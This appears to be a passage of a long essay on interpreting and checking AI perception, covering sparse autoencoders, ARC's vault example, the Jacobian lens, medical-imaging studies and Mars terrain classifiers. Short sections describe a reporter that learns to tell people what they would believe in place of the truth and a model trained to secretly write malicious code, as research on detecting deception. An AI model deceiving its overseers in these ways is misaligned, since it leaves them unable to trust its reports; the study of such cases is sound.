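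A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has its own prior that only a few features are active at once, so someone who reads "cat face" in its output is relying on that prior as well as on the network's activity.

People then have to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DINOv2, a large vision network, and found features for the shadows of dogs, for the edges of petals, and for barbers but not their clients. Most people wouldn't have thought to probe for features this specific. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of images doesn't show that a feature influences what the network does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis that researchers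 should test by changing the feature.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an SAE finds the features that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activity should find them too. Fel and colleagues tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. They paired the features from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no good match in the other.

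The proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, keeps each feature direction close to a weighted average of the vision network's actual activity. This raised the score to 0.93.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler reason for the improvement. The archetypal SAEs had all started from the same feature directions, so the two runs agreed completely before training, while the ordinary SAEs had started from different random directions. They gave an ordinary SAE the shared start and compared the results on DINOv2. Distances in the table are 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so lower values mean closer agreement.

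| Type of SAE | Starting directions | Distance between two runs | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The archetypal constraint made agreement worse when both types of SAE had the same start. In a separate test on a language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts also converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The vision test used only pictures of rabbits, so other images might give different numbers. But the objection to the original comparison would still hold, because two runs that begin with identical features can't show that training leads to the same features.

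Larger studies of retraining have used language models, and their results vary widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of features were shared across seeds for one SAE on Llama 3 8B. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of several settings on a small model. About 64 per cent of features appeared in all three when 64 features could be active at once, but only 3.4 per cent did when 256 could.

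In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on 96 SAEs they trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable features occupied much the same region of the activity space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. In the cat example, one run might describe the plane using the whisker and ear directions, and another using two directions between them. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the next word, so a cautious user could ignore the unstable ones.

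That would not make the remaining labels trustworthy. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs produced plausible explanations of language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Aligned Training* proposes another way to make features more consistent, by tying the direction that detects each feature to the direction that rebuilds it. This improved agreement between seeds in language models, but the experiments did not cover vision.

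### The guarded vault

Another approach is to train a network to report what it represents. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult. In its main example, cameras film a vault that holds a diamond, and a machine learns to predict what they will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, the machine may have to represent things the cameras don't show, including whether somebody has tampered with a camera.

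The owners want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they add a reporter, a part of the system that takes the predictor's internal activity as input and answers questions in plain language. They train it on cases where people can work out the answer from the video. Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

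| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Both reporters give the same answers in the first two cases, and people label the third one incorrectly. If ten of a thousand training cases involve tampering that nobody noticed, the translator's answers differ from ten labels while the simulator's match all thousand, so training would favour the simulator. A probe for "the diamond is there" has the same weakness, since it might pick out the direction for "the picture shows a diamond" instead.

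Gregory also expected clear but false messages, but from a machine that had failed to adapt to its new world. The vault's predictor has adapted and represents the theft correctly, yet the reporter still sends a clear but false message because people trained it on answers they found convincing. Gregory's dilemma leaves out this case, which is in some ways worse for the user because improving the machine's perception would not correct the message.

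Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a case in which each one would fail. One is for people to label the training cases more carefully, using extra sensors or other AI systems. A reporter could then learn to simulate these better-informed people, and it would still be wrong about any tampering they missed.

Engineers could also penalise complicated reporters, hoping that simulating a person is more complicated than translating. But translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's way of describing the world differs more from ours. Gregory's third assumption matters here because translation should be easier if networks come to share people's categories. Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, since a difficult translation could take longer than a simulation.

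Another idea is to ask many related questions and penalise contradictions. This would catch careless lies, but a person fooled by the camera can hold consistent beliefs, so a good simulation of that person would pass. The false 9 in the digit experiment passed its consistency check for a similar reason.

According to Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, no proposal has survived ARC's search for counterexamples. This standard is demanding because a single imaginable failure is enough to reject a method, and the search does not show how often the method would fail in practice. In a talk announced in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano took a more practical approach, arguing that a method would be very useful even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. One of his examples is a video model that infers the positions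 and speeds of objects to predict the next frame.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a tool that reads words from a model's activity without training a reporter on people's answers. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the model's last layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

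$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer ℓ and position *t*. Multiplying a new activity vector by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its usual effect on the last layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate this general tendency from what the model is about to say in one text.

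When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. With this part of its activity suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses these representations, and a probe alone cannot provide such evidence.

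The lens also revealed content that a model's output left out, which is what the vault's owners need. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But the researchers could recognise those words as meaningful because they already knew about the training. A user who did not know what to expect might find a list of single words harder to interpret.

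Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Apart from some extensions, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens reads. If the vault's predictor represented tampering in a form it had never learned to connect with words, the lens could miss that representation. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

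The study was mainly about language, but in one example that used an image, the lens indicated that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a face. So the method can pick up some visual content once it has entered a language model, though one example doesn't show how often the readings are right. A list of words also describes a scene poorly, because it might include "wall" without showing where the wall stands or how far it leans. A network that turns MRI data into an image has no vocabulary for the lens to use.

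*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) comes closer to a visual counterpart. The researchers take a feature that an SAE has found in the image encoder of a vision-language model, strengthen it while the model processes a blank white image, and ask the model to describe the image. Since the image contains nothing, the description should depend on the feature. This is better evidence than a description of the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, which may share many irrelevant details. But Asadi and colleagues found that models can also describe images they were never given, so a convincing test needs to compare the description with the one the model gives for the same blank image when the feature is not strengthened. The method also describes only one feature at a time, while a user would need to know how all the active features combine into a scene.

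### An accurate reading of a wrong hypothesis

If one of these tools eventually worked perfectly, it would show that the two-pixel system's interpretation is (5,5), with 95 per cent confidence. The tool's reading of the system would be just as accurate if the actual scene were (10,0). The user could not determine from the system's internal activity alone whether the interpretation was true.

Such a tool would be most useful where a network's activity contains more information than its answer, as with the dog's fifth leg or the tampered camera. It might also reveal that a report's "no fracture" came from the wording of the question, not the X-ray. In these cases, the user would have good reason to reject the answer.

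Reading a network's internal activity cannot recover what the sensor missed. A network computes its activity from its measurement, so if two scenes give the same measurement, any difference in the activity is due to chance. In the experiment by Iagaru and colleagues, a U-Net missed a cyst. Someone who could read every number inside the network would have found no reliable sign of the cyst either, so a doctor would have needed another scan.

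## Experiments on people who check machine perception

A doctor who cannot order another scan can still check a network's report. She can look at the image herself, learn which features the network responds to and look for those, or wait to see whether the patient falls ill. Each gives her some access to the patient that is independent of the network. Gregory's fifth assumption rules out such access. Experiments with radiologists and eye doctors give some idea of how useful it is.

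### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They measured success with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). When a network scores images for "Black", the AUC is the probability that a random Black patient's image scores higher than a random image of someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

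The models predicted patients' race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT and 0.81 from mammograms. For chest X-rays, the AUC stayed above 0.9 on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images, but the study did not test radiologists on the task.

The researchers could not find an explanation. A model given only patients' body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given only their diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the AUC to 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. After training on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group, however, the AUC was only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced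 training set may have been too small.

They also degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. Networks trained on the filtered images still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks on one square at a time. The AUC for telling White patients from others ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle square to 0.88 for the top middle one.

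A hospital can easily check a network's prediction of a patient's race against the patient's record, but it is much harder to check whether a network used race to reach a result of "no pneumonia". Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a network used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images. This is a little too strong, because a radiologist who saw pneumonia on an X-ray that the network had classified as clear would notice the mistake. She would miss the racial pattern, since she does not usually know the patients' race, but a hospital that sorted the network's errors by race would find it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits.

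### What the networks may have used

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise several later explanations. One group found that technical settings, such as the direction in which the X-ray beam crosses the chest, contribute heavily to predictions of race. Another predicted race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without using their positions.

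Beam direction alone cannot reliably identify a patient's race from an X-ray. In the images studied in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam passed from front to back for 75.9 per cent of the X-rays of White patients and 68.9 per cent of those of Black patients. A classifier using only beam direction would have an AUC of about 0.535. The study also generated X-rays in which the features associated with race were stronger or weaker. Experts who examined them found the differences in the bones, the upper lungs and the position of the collarbones.

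*RadDiff* (2026) compares sets of images that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, and concludes that the predictions rest largely on non-biological factors. This is plausible, but the classifier may not have used the differences found between the two sets. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* supports the conclusion with evidence from ultrasound videos of the heart. It found that networks could predict age and sex from the videos, but predicted race less accurately, especially at other hospitals. The networks seem to have predicted race from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

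The evidence that networks trained to diagnose disease also encode patients' race has weakened. Banerjee and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from such a network's internal activity and got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen used the same method and got 0.64. They had kept only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and their test set had the same number of cases of each disease for every racial group. The AUC was 0.62 on images from another hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and hardly affected the diagnoses.

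They also cite work in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that training on diagnosis added little. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that affect patients' health. Their experiments did not measure this, but they did establish that an image can contain usable information that experts looking at it do not notice.

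### Readers who receive wrong advice

A cancer on a mammogram is at least sometimes visible, so a radiologist should be able to catch a program's mistake by looking. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists some deliberately wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

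| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare good advice with bad advice, so correct suggestions may account for part of the gap by helping readers with the other mammograms. The size of the effect in a hospital would also depend on how often the advice is wrong. If that share is *q*, a reader's overall accuracy is

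$$A=(1-q)\,a_{\text{right}}+q\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two *a* terms are the accuracies in the table. At the experiment's own rate of 30 per cent, this gives 71 per cent for the very experienced readers and 62 per cent for the inexperienced ones. The suggestions themselves were right 70 per cent of the time. A clinic that accepted every suggestion without looking would have done about as well as one that employed the best of these readers to check them.

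At an error rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives 80 and 77 per cent, so readers' dependence on the advice would be hard to see in a hospital's results. It would become visible if the program were used in unfamiliar conditions and *q* rose. The formula assumes, probably optimistically, that readers follow a better program no more readily than a worse one.

Later work on brain scans found less effect on experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined twenty scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the marks pointed to harmless features of the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. With so few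 readers in each group, one unusual reader could change these figures a good deal.

Telling clinicians about a program's weaknesses may not protect them from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In another experiment, with pathology slides, a program improved readers' overall performance but led to mistakes on hard cases. The review found no comparable experiment with live ultrasound, where the person doing the scan can move the probe and look again.

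Another possible safeguard is to show a number beside the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging residents saw a numerical risk estimate next to a written interpretation that was sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers counted automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's advice, whenever a resident's answer matched the wrong interpretation. But residents can make the same mistake unaided, so the count needs to be compared with their answers to the same cases without advice. The number and the wrong interpretation also appeared together, so readers cannot tell from a wrong answer what effect the number had.

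### Michie's test

If people cannot check a machine's perception by looking because they do not know what to look for, they could be taught. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes three criteria for machine learning that the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A machine meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone.

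*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) expresses the last condition as a difference between two randomly chosen groups of people:

$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}-\tau_h$$

Here $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score people get on new cases after briefly studying the machine's explanation, and $\tau_h$ is the average score of people who studied only examples. The explanation must be out of sight during the test. A machine can meet the criterion only if $\tau_{ex}$ exceeds $\tau_h$ by more than chance would explain.

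According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of a machine that met this standard. Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai tested machine-learned rules for simple two-player games. Rules within a "cognitive window", the paper's term for a limit on what learners can handle, helped people do significantly better than learning by themselves, but rules outside it left them significantly worse off than no explanation at all. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports that the explanations language models wrote in 2025 were not yet good enough to teach people an active-learning strategy, a way of choosing which example to ask about next.

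In these demonstrations, the machine had learned a rule that someone could put into words. A vision network's knowledge consists of millions of weights, so someone has to work out what the network has learned before anyone can teach it to people.

### Learning to see sex in the retina

Eye doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina reveals a patient's sex until a network predicted it in 2018 with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that the result had not yet been replicated. It has since held up reasonably well. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a model on 84,743 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. The model was right on 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from another clinic.

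In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to use such a network to teach people. They trained their own on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, then used interpretability tools to find which parts of an image influenced its output and which changes to an eye would shift that output toward "male" or "female". Eyes altered to be more "male" had more prominent vessels and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

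They used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes that could be measured, and tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. Nine were confirmed, and five of those were confirmed again on another 400 photographs. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc. The sharper disc was one of the ideas that failed. Because the patients' sex was on record, these tests did not depend on the network being right.

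The researchers then taught people to tell male from female eyes in retinal photographs. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs first saw pairs of eyes, one male and one female, and picked the male one. They then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs, with the right answer revealed after each.

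| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved by about 14 percentage points. Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long experience. Novices performed as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, so finding the feature seems to be harder than learning to use it.

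An AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so we can compare it directly with these scores. The researchers' network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. They suggest that people may have picked up everything the network had learned.

The five features may not fully explain people's scores. The average male and female eyes differed very little on them. If the measurements are roughly bell-shaped, the best feature, the number of vessel junctions, would identify the male eye in only about 58 per cent of pairs. All five together would reach about 65 per cent if they were independent, but four of them describe the same vessels. People scored 66 per cent, so some of them may have learned other cues from the 50 practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences. Since everyone received both the presentation and the practice,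 the experiment cannot separate their effects. It therefore does not quite meet Michie's criterion, which would require a group that studied only the examples.

The lesson may also not apply to diseased eyes. A later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, found that a network's maps highlighted the centre of the retina in female eyes but the optic disc and outer vessels in male ones. If the cues are in different places in diseased eyes, a doctor trained on healthy ones would look in the wrong place. Researchers can also find such cues without a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 for judging sex in young adults by combining measurements that eye specialists already knew how to make.

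People who have learned enough to beat chance are still far from able to check a good network. Suppose a person who is right on 66 per cent of pairs checks a network that is right on 97 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 35 per cent of pairs, and the network will be right in 94 per cent of those disagreements, so a person who overruled it each time would introduce far more errors than they corrected. Michie's criterion requires only that people improve, which makes it too weak as a test of checkability. It can also be too strict, because people can test a category such as "class 41 ground" without learning to recognise it.

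### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

Doctors usually investigate soon after a screening program flags a possible cancer, but if it misses one, nobody has a reason to look further, and the mistake comes to light only if the woman later develops symptoms or has another examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of screening with and without AI. It defines an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round.

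Researchers assigned half of 105,934 women to a control group and half to a group screened with AI. The control group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

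ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 per cent reduction. In numbers of women, it is roughly 82 cancers against 93. Two counts of that size would often differ by 11 or more through chance alone. What the trial set out to show, and did show, is that the AI group's rate was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

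There is better evidence of a benefit in the sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{detected at screening}}{\text{detected at screening}+\text{interval cancers}}$$

epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the control group's 73.8 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. But a program can raise sensitivity by finding more cancers at screening even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, and some of the extra ones might never have caused illness. Waiting cannot settle that for an individual, because doctors treat the cancers they find. ecancer's report that fewer women in the AI group went on to have aggressive or advanced cancers is some reassurance.

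MASAI and the wrong-advice experiments measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Dratsch's team chose the errors and made them frequent, while the Swedish radiologists used a real program with its own error rate. Those radiologists could have been misled just as easily when the program was wrong and still have missed no more cancers overall. The trial also tested people and software together. Researchers cannot tell from an interval cancer alone whether the program gave a low score to a visible tumour, the radiologist overlooked a marked one, or the tumour grew after the mammogram.

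Researchers can avoid the wait by using old images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 2010 to 2013, for which two years of follow-up had already established who had cancer. Radiologists read them first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Half the women in the set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the Swedish trial's control group. One aim of the study was to find out how such a high proportion affects readers. Old images also come from earlier patients and equipment, which may differ from today's.

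### The price of a check

A radiologist's opinion is most independent if she records it before seeing the program's result, but that takes a full reading, which uses up the time the program was supposed to save. The MASAI trial saved time by sending many mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, which removed a human check from the images the program rated low-risk. In an accelerated MRI scan, a network reconstructs the image, and the radiologist may have no other image to read.

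The retina lesson lasted 15 minutes, but preparing it took thousands of photographs from patients whose sex was on record. Without those records, Delavari and colleagues could not have discarded the nine ideas that failed. They would have taught all 14, and their pupils could not have known which ones were wrong. Users face the same problem when a machine reports something nobody has yet measured.

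Patients bear the consequences of waiting for outcomes. The trial followed more than 100,000 women for two years to compare about 175 interval cancers, and the women with those cancers learned that screening had missed something only when they were diagnosed. The results also apply to the program used in the trial, which its maker may have replaced by the time they are available. Waiting doesn't always provide an answer, either. For example, if a surgeon repairs an aneurysm because a program classified it as dangerous, nobody will find out whether it would have burst.

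## Records of machines at work in unfamiliar conditions

In most of the experiments described so far, someone knew the right answer. When a machine makes a mistake at work, people have to work out the right answer afterwards from whatever records survive. How they do this bears on Gregory's fifth assumption, that the user has no other access to the scene. The mistakes bear on his second, that knowledge fitted to one environment misleads in another. The cases in this section come from Mars, which is the closest to Gregory's alien world, and from two road crashes that investigators reconstructed almost second by second.

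### A helicopter over bare sand

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, flew 72 times on Mars before a crash on 18 January 2024 ended its mission. Engineers designed all of its navigation rules and none came from training data, so it was not a learned perceptual system. *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the helicopter, outlines the method. A camera photographed the ground, and an algorithm used the apparent movement of rocks, boulders and ridges to help calculate the helicopter's position and velocity.

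According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed Ingenuity's navigation system for the flat, pebbly ground of its five planned flights. By its last flight, the helicopter was among steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. Over perfectly uniform sand, a camera would record the same picture whether the helicopter hovered or drifted sideways. Real sand is not that uniform, but about 20 seconds after take-off the system could no longer find enough features to track. About 12 seconds later, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

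JPL's engineers think the Ingenuity Mars helicopter came down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped so quickly that its rotor blades snapped. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, said that other scenarios also fit the data. SpaceNews reports that he called the bland terrain the root cause, possibly in combination with steep slopes.

The crash supports a broad version of the second assumption, because a method that worked over pebbles failed over sand, but it is not evidence about learned priors in particular. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* records that the smooth ground had caused a rough landing two flights before the crash, and The Christian Science Monitor's *'The little helicopter that could'* describes an emergency landing on the next flight, on 6 January. The controllers knew the terrain was a problem, but the helicopter could take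 off only from where it had come down.

JPL engineers re-established contact with the Ingenuity helicopter the day after it crashed, and pictures showing its broken blades arrived six days after the flight. The engineers worked from flight data and photographs taken afterwards, and JPL presented its conclusions in December, almost eleven months after the crash. The Perseverance rover had also photographed the wreck, with part of a blade lying about 15 metres away.

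### Terrain classifiers trained on Mars photographs

Researchers have tested learned systems many times on photographs from rovers. In *Mixed-domain Training Improves Multi-Mission Terrain Segmentation*, Vincent, Yepremyan and colleagues (2022) trained networks to label each pixel as soil, bedrock, sand or big rock. Volunteers labelled the training images, about 16,000 from Curiosity and 1,321 from Perseverance, and experts labelled the test images. The table gives the share of pixels that the better version of the network labelled correctly.

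| Training images | Curiosity test (322 images) | Perseverance test (49 images) |
|---|---|---|
| From the same rover only | 96.5% | 73.2% |
| From both rovers | 97.0% | 79.6% |

Perseverance's lower scores may come from its small training set rather than from harder terrain. It is more informative to compare two networks tested on Curiosity's images. The one trained only on Perseverance's images did more than 50 per cent worse than the one trained on images from both rovers. A shortage of training images can't explain this, because a network trained on 173 images, most of them from Curiosity, labelled over 90 per cent of Curiosity's pixels correctly. Perseverance had visited only 5 sites by then, compared with Curiosity's 77, so its pictures were less varied. They were also in colour, while the test images were grey, and that difference could explain some of the drop.

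The overall score also obscured a dangerous weakness in detecting big rocks. In one version, the network labelled 79.5 per cent of Perseverance's pixels correctly but found only 12 per cent of those showing big rocks. It tended to label pixels as soil, the most common class in that rover's training images. Vincent and colleagues then changed the training to give more weight to rare classes and to those the network was missing. The retrained network found 48 per cent of the big-rock pixels, although its overall accuracy fell to 77.2 per cent. An engineer who chose by overall accuracy alone would therefore have picked the earlier version.

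A more recent system coped better with new ground, though the ground was not very new. Durai and Doran (2026), in *MANTLE*, took the vision network DINOv2, left it exactly as it was, and trained a small network on its output to outline boulders in Curiosity's photographs. They scored the outlines by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* is the set of pixels the network marks as boulder and *B* is the set inside the reference outline. If each has 100 pixels and they share 85, the score is 85/115, or 0.74. The network scored 0.753 on images from the same part of the mission as its training images and 0.735 on 53 images from later in the drive. Most of its worst results involved pebbles and small rocks, which hardly matter to a rover. But the researchers used a vision-language model to select only photographs containing boulders, so the test doesn't show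 how often the network would mark a boulder on empty ground.

Durai and Doran also propose a solution to Gregory's dilemma that he did not consider. Their machine would carry the large network permanently. People on Earth would study its pictures, train small additional networks for new tasks and send them to the machine by radio. The boulder network is about 2.9 megabytes, compared with 85 for DINOv2. People would still write the cards, so the reports would stay in human categories. Durai and Doran have not yet tested the idea on hardware like a rover's, and it works only for things that people can recognise in the pictures.

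### Whose truth is it?

For most of these tests, the ground truth is a person's judgment of a photograph. *nnMNet* (Lee and Chen, 2026) reports ambiguous labels, imprecise boundaries and missing objects in the existing collections. Its network matched the reference labels well on three collections, with average IoU scores of 0.83 to 0.88, but two of the three consist of computer-generated scenes. The labels for those scenes are exact because the software that drew each rock also recorded its position, but they describe only a simulated Mars.

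People who build test sets often remove disagreement between experts. Three experts had to agree on every labelled pixel in Vincent and colleagues' Curiosity test. *Mars-Bench* (2025) merges categories that experts find hard to tell apart, such as different kinds of granular terrain. Both practices make the scores more reliable but leave out the cases in which a second opinion would be most useful.

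A rover's wheels provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, assembled 43,000 images from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, along with measurements of wheel slip:

$$S=\frac{\lVert p_{\text{wheel}}-p_{\text{visual}}\rVert}{d_{\text{wheel}}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the rover's position estimated from its wheel rotation and its position estimated from its cameras. The denominator is the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 10 metres and the rover has moved 7 metres straight ahead, the slip is 0.3.

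Their network predicts slip from a photograph before the rover reaches the ground in question. It gives a median prediction $q_{50}$, a low one $q_{10}$ and a high one $q_{90}$, and the planner treats the ground as costly if either the expected slip or the uncertainty is large:

$$\text{cost}=\max(q_{90}-q_{10},\;q_{50})$$

Suppose the median predicted slip for a patch of sand is only 0.05, but the predictions range from 0.02 at the low end to 0.40 at the high end. The planner's penalty for the patch is the width of that range, 0.38, so it tends to avoid the patch despite the low median. This is one way to make a machine cautious where its training may not apply, provided that the range does widen on unfamiliar ground.

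On 35 Martian days of driving that the researchers had kept out of training, the network found 69.5 per cent of the hazardous pixels, and 83.5 per cent of those it flagged were hazardous. "Hazardous" meant ground with unusually high slip or protruding rocks. The slip measurement relies on the cameras to track the rover's movement, so as a check it could fail on sand as bland as the sand beneath Ingenuity. It also exists only for ground that the rover drove over. In training, the researchers' examples of bad ground included rocks and ripples that the planners had avoided and the rover had never driven over.

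The network also ran, without retraining, on a rover in a test yard on Earth, the reverse of the journey made by Gregory's probe. The rover steered round several boulders, but its planner still used the ordinary height map from its stereo cameras, which can reveal a boulder without any learning.

### A route planned from orbit

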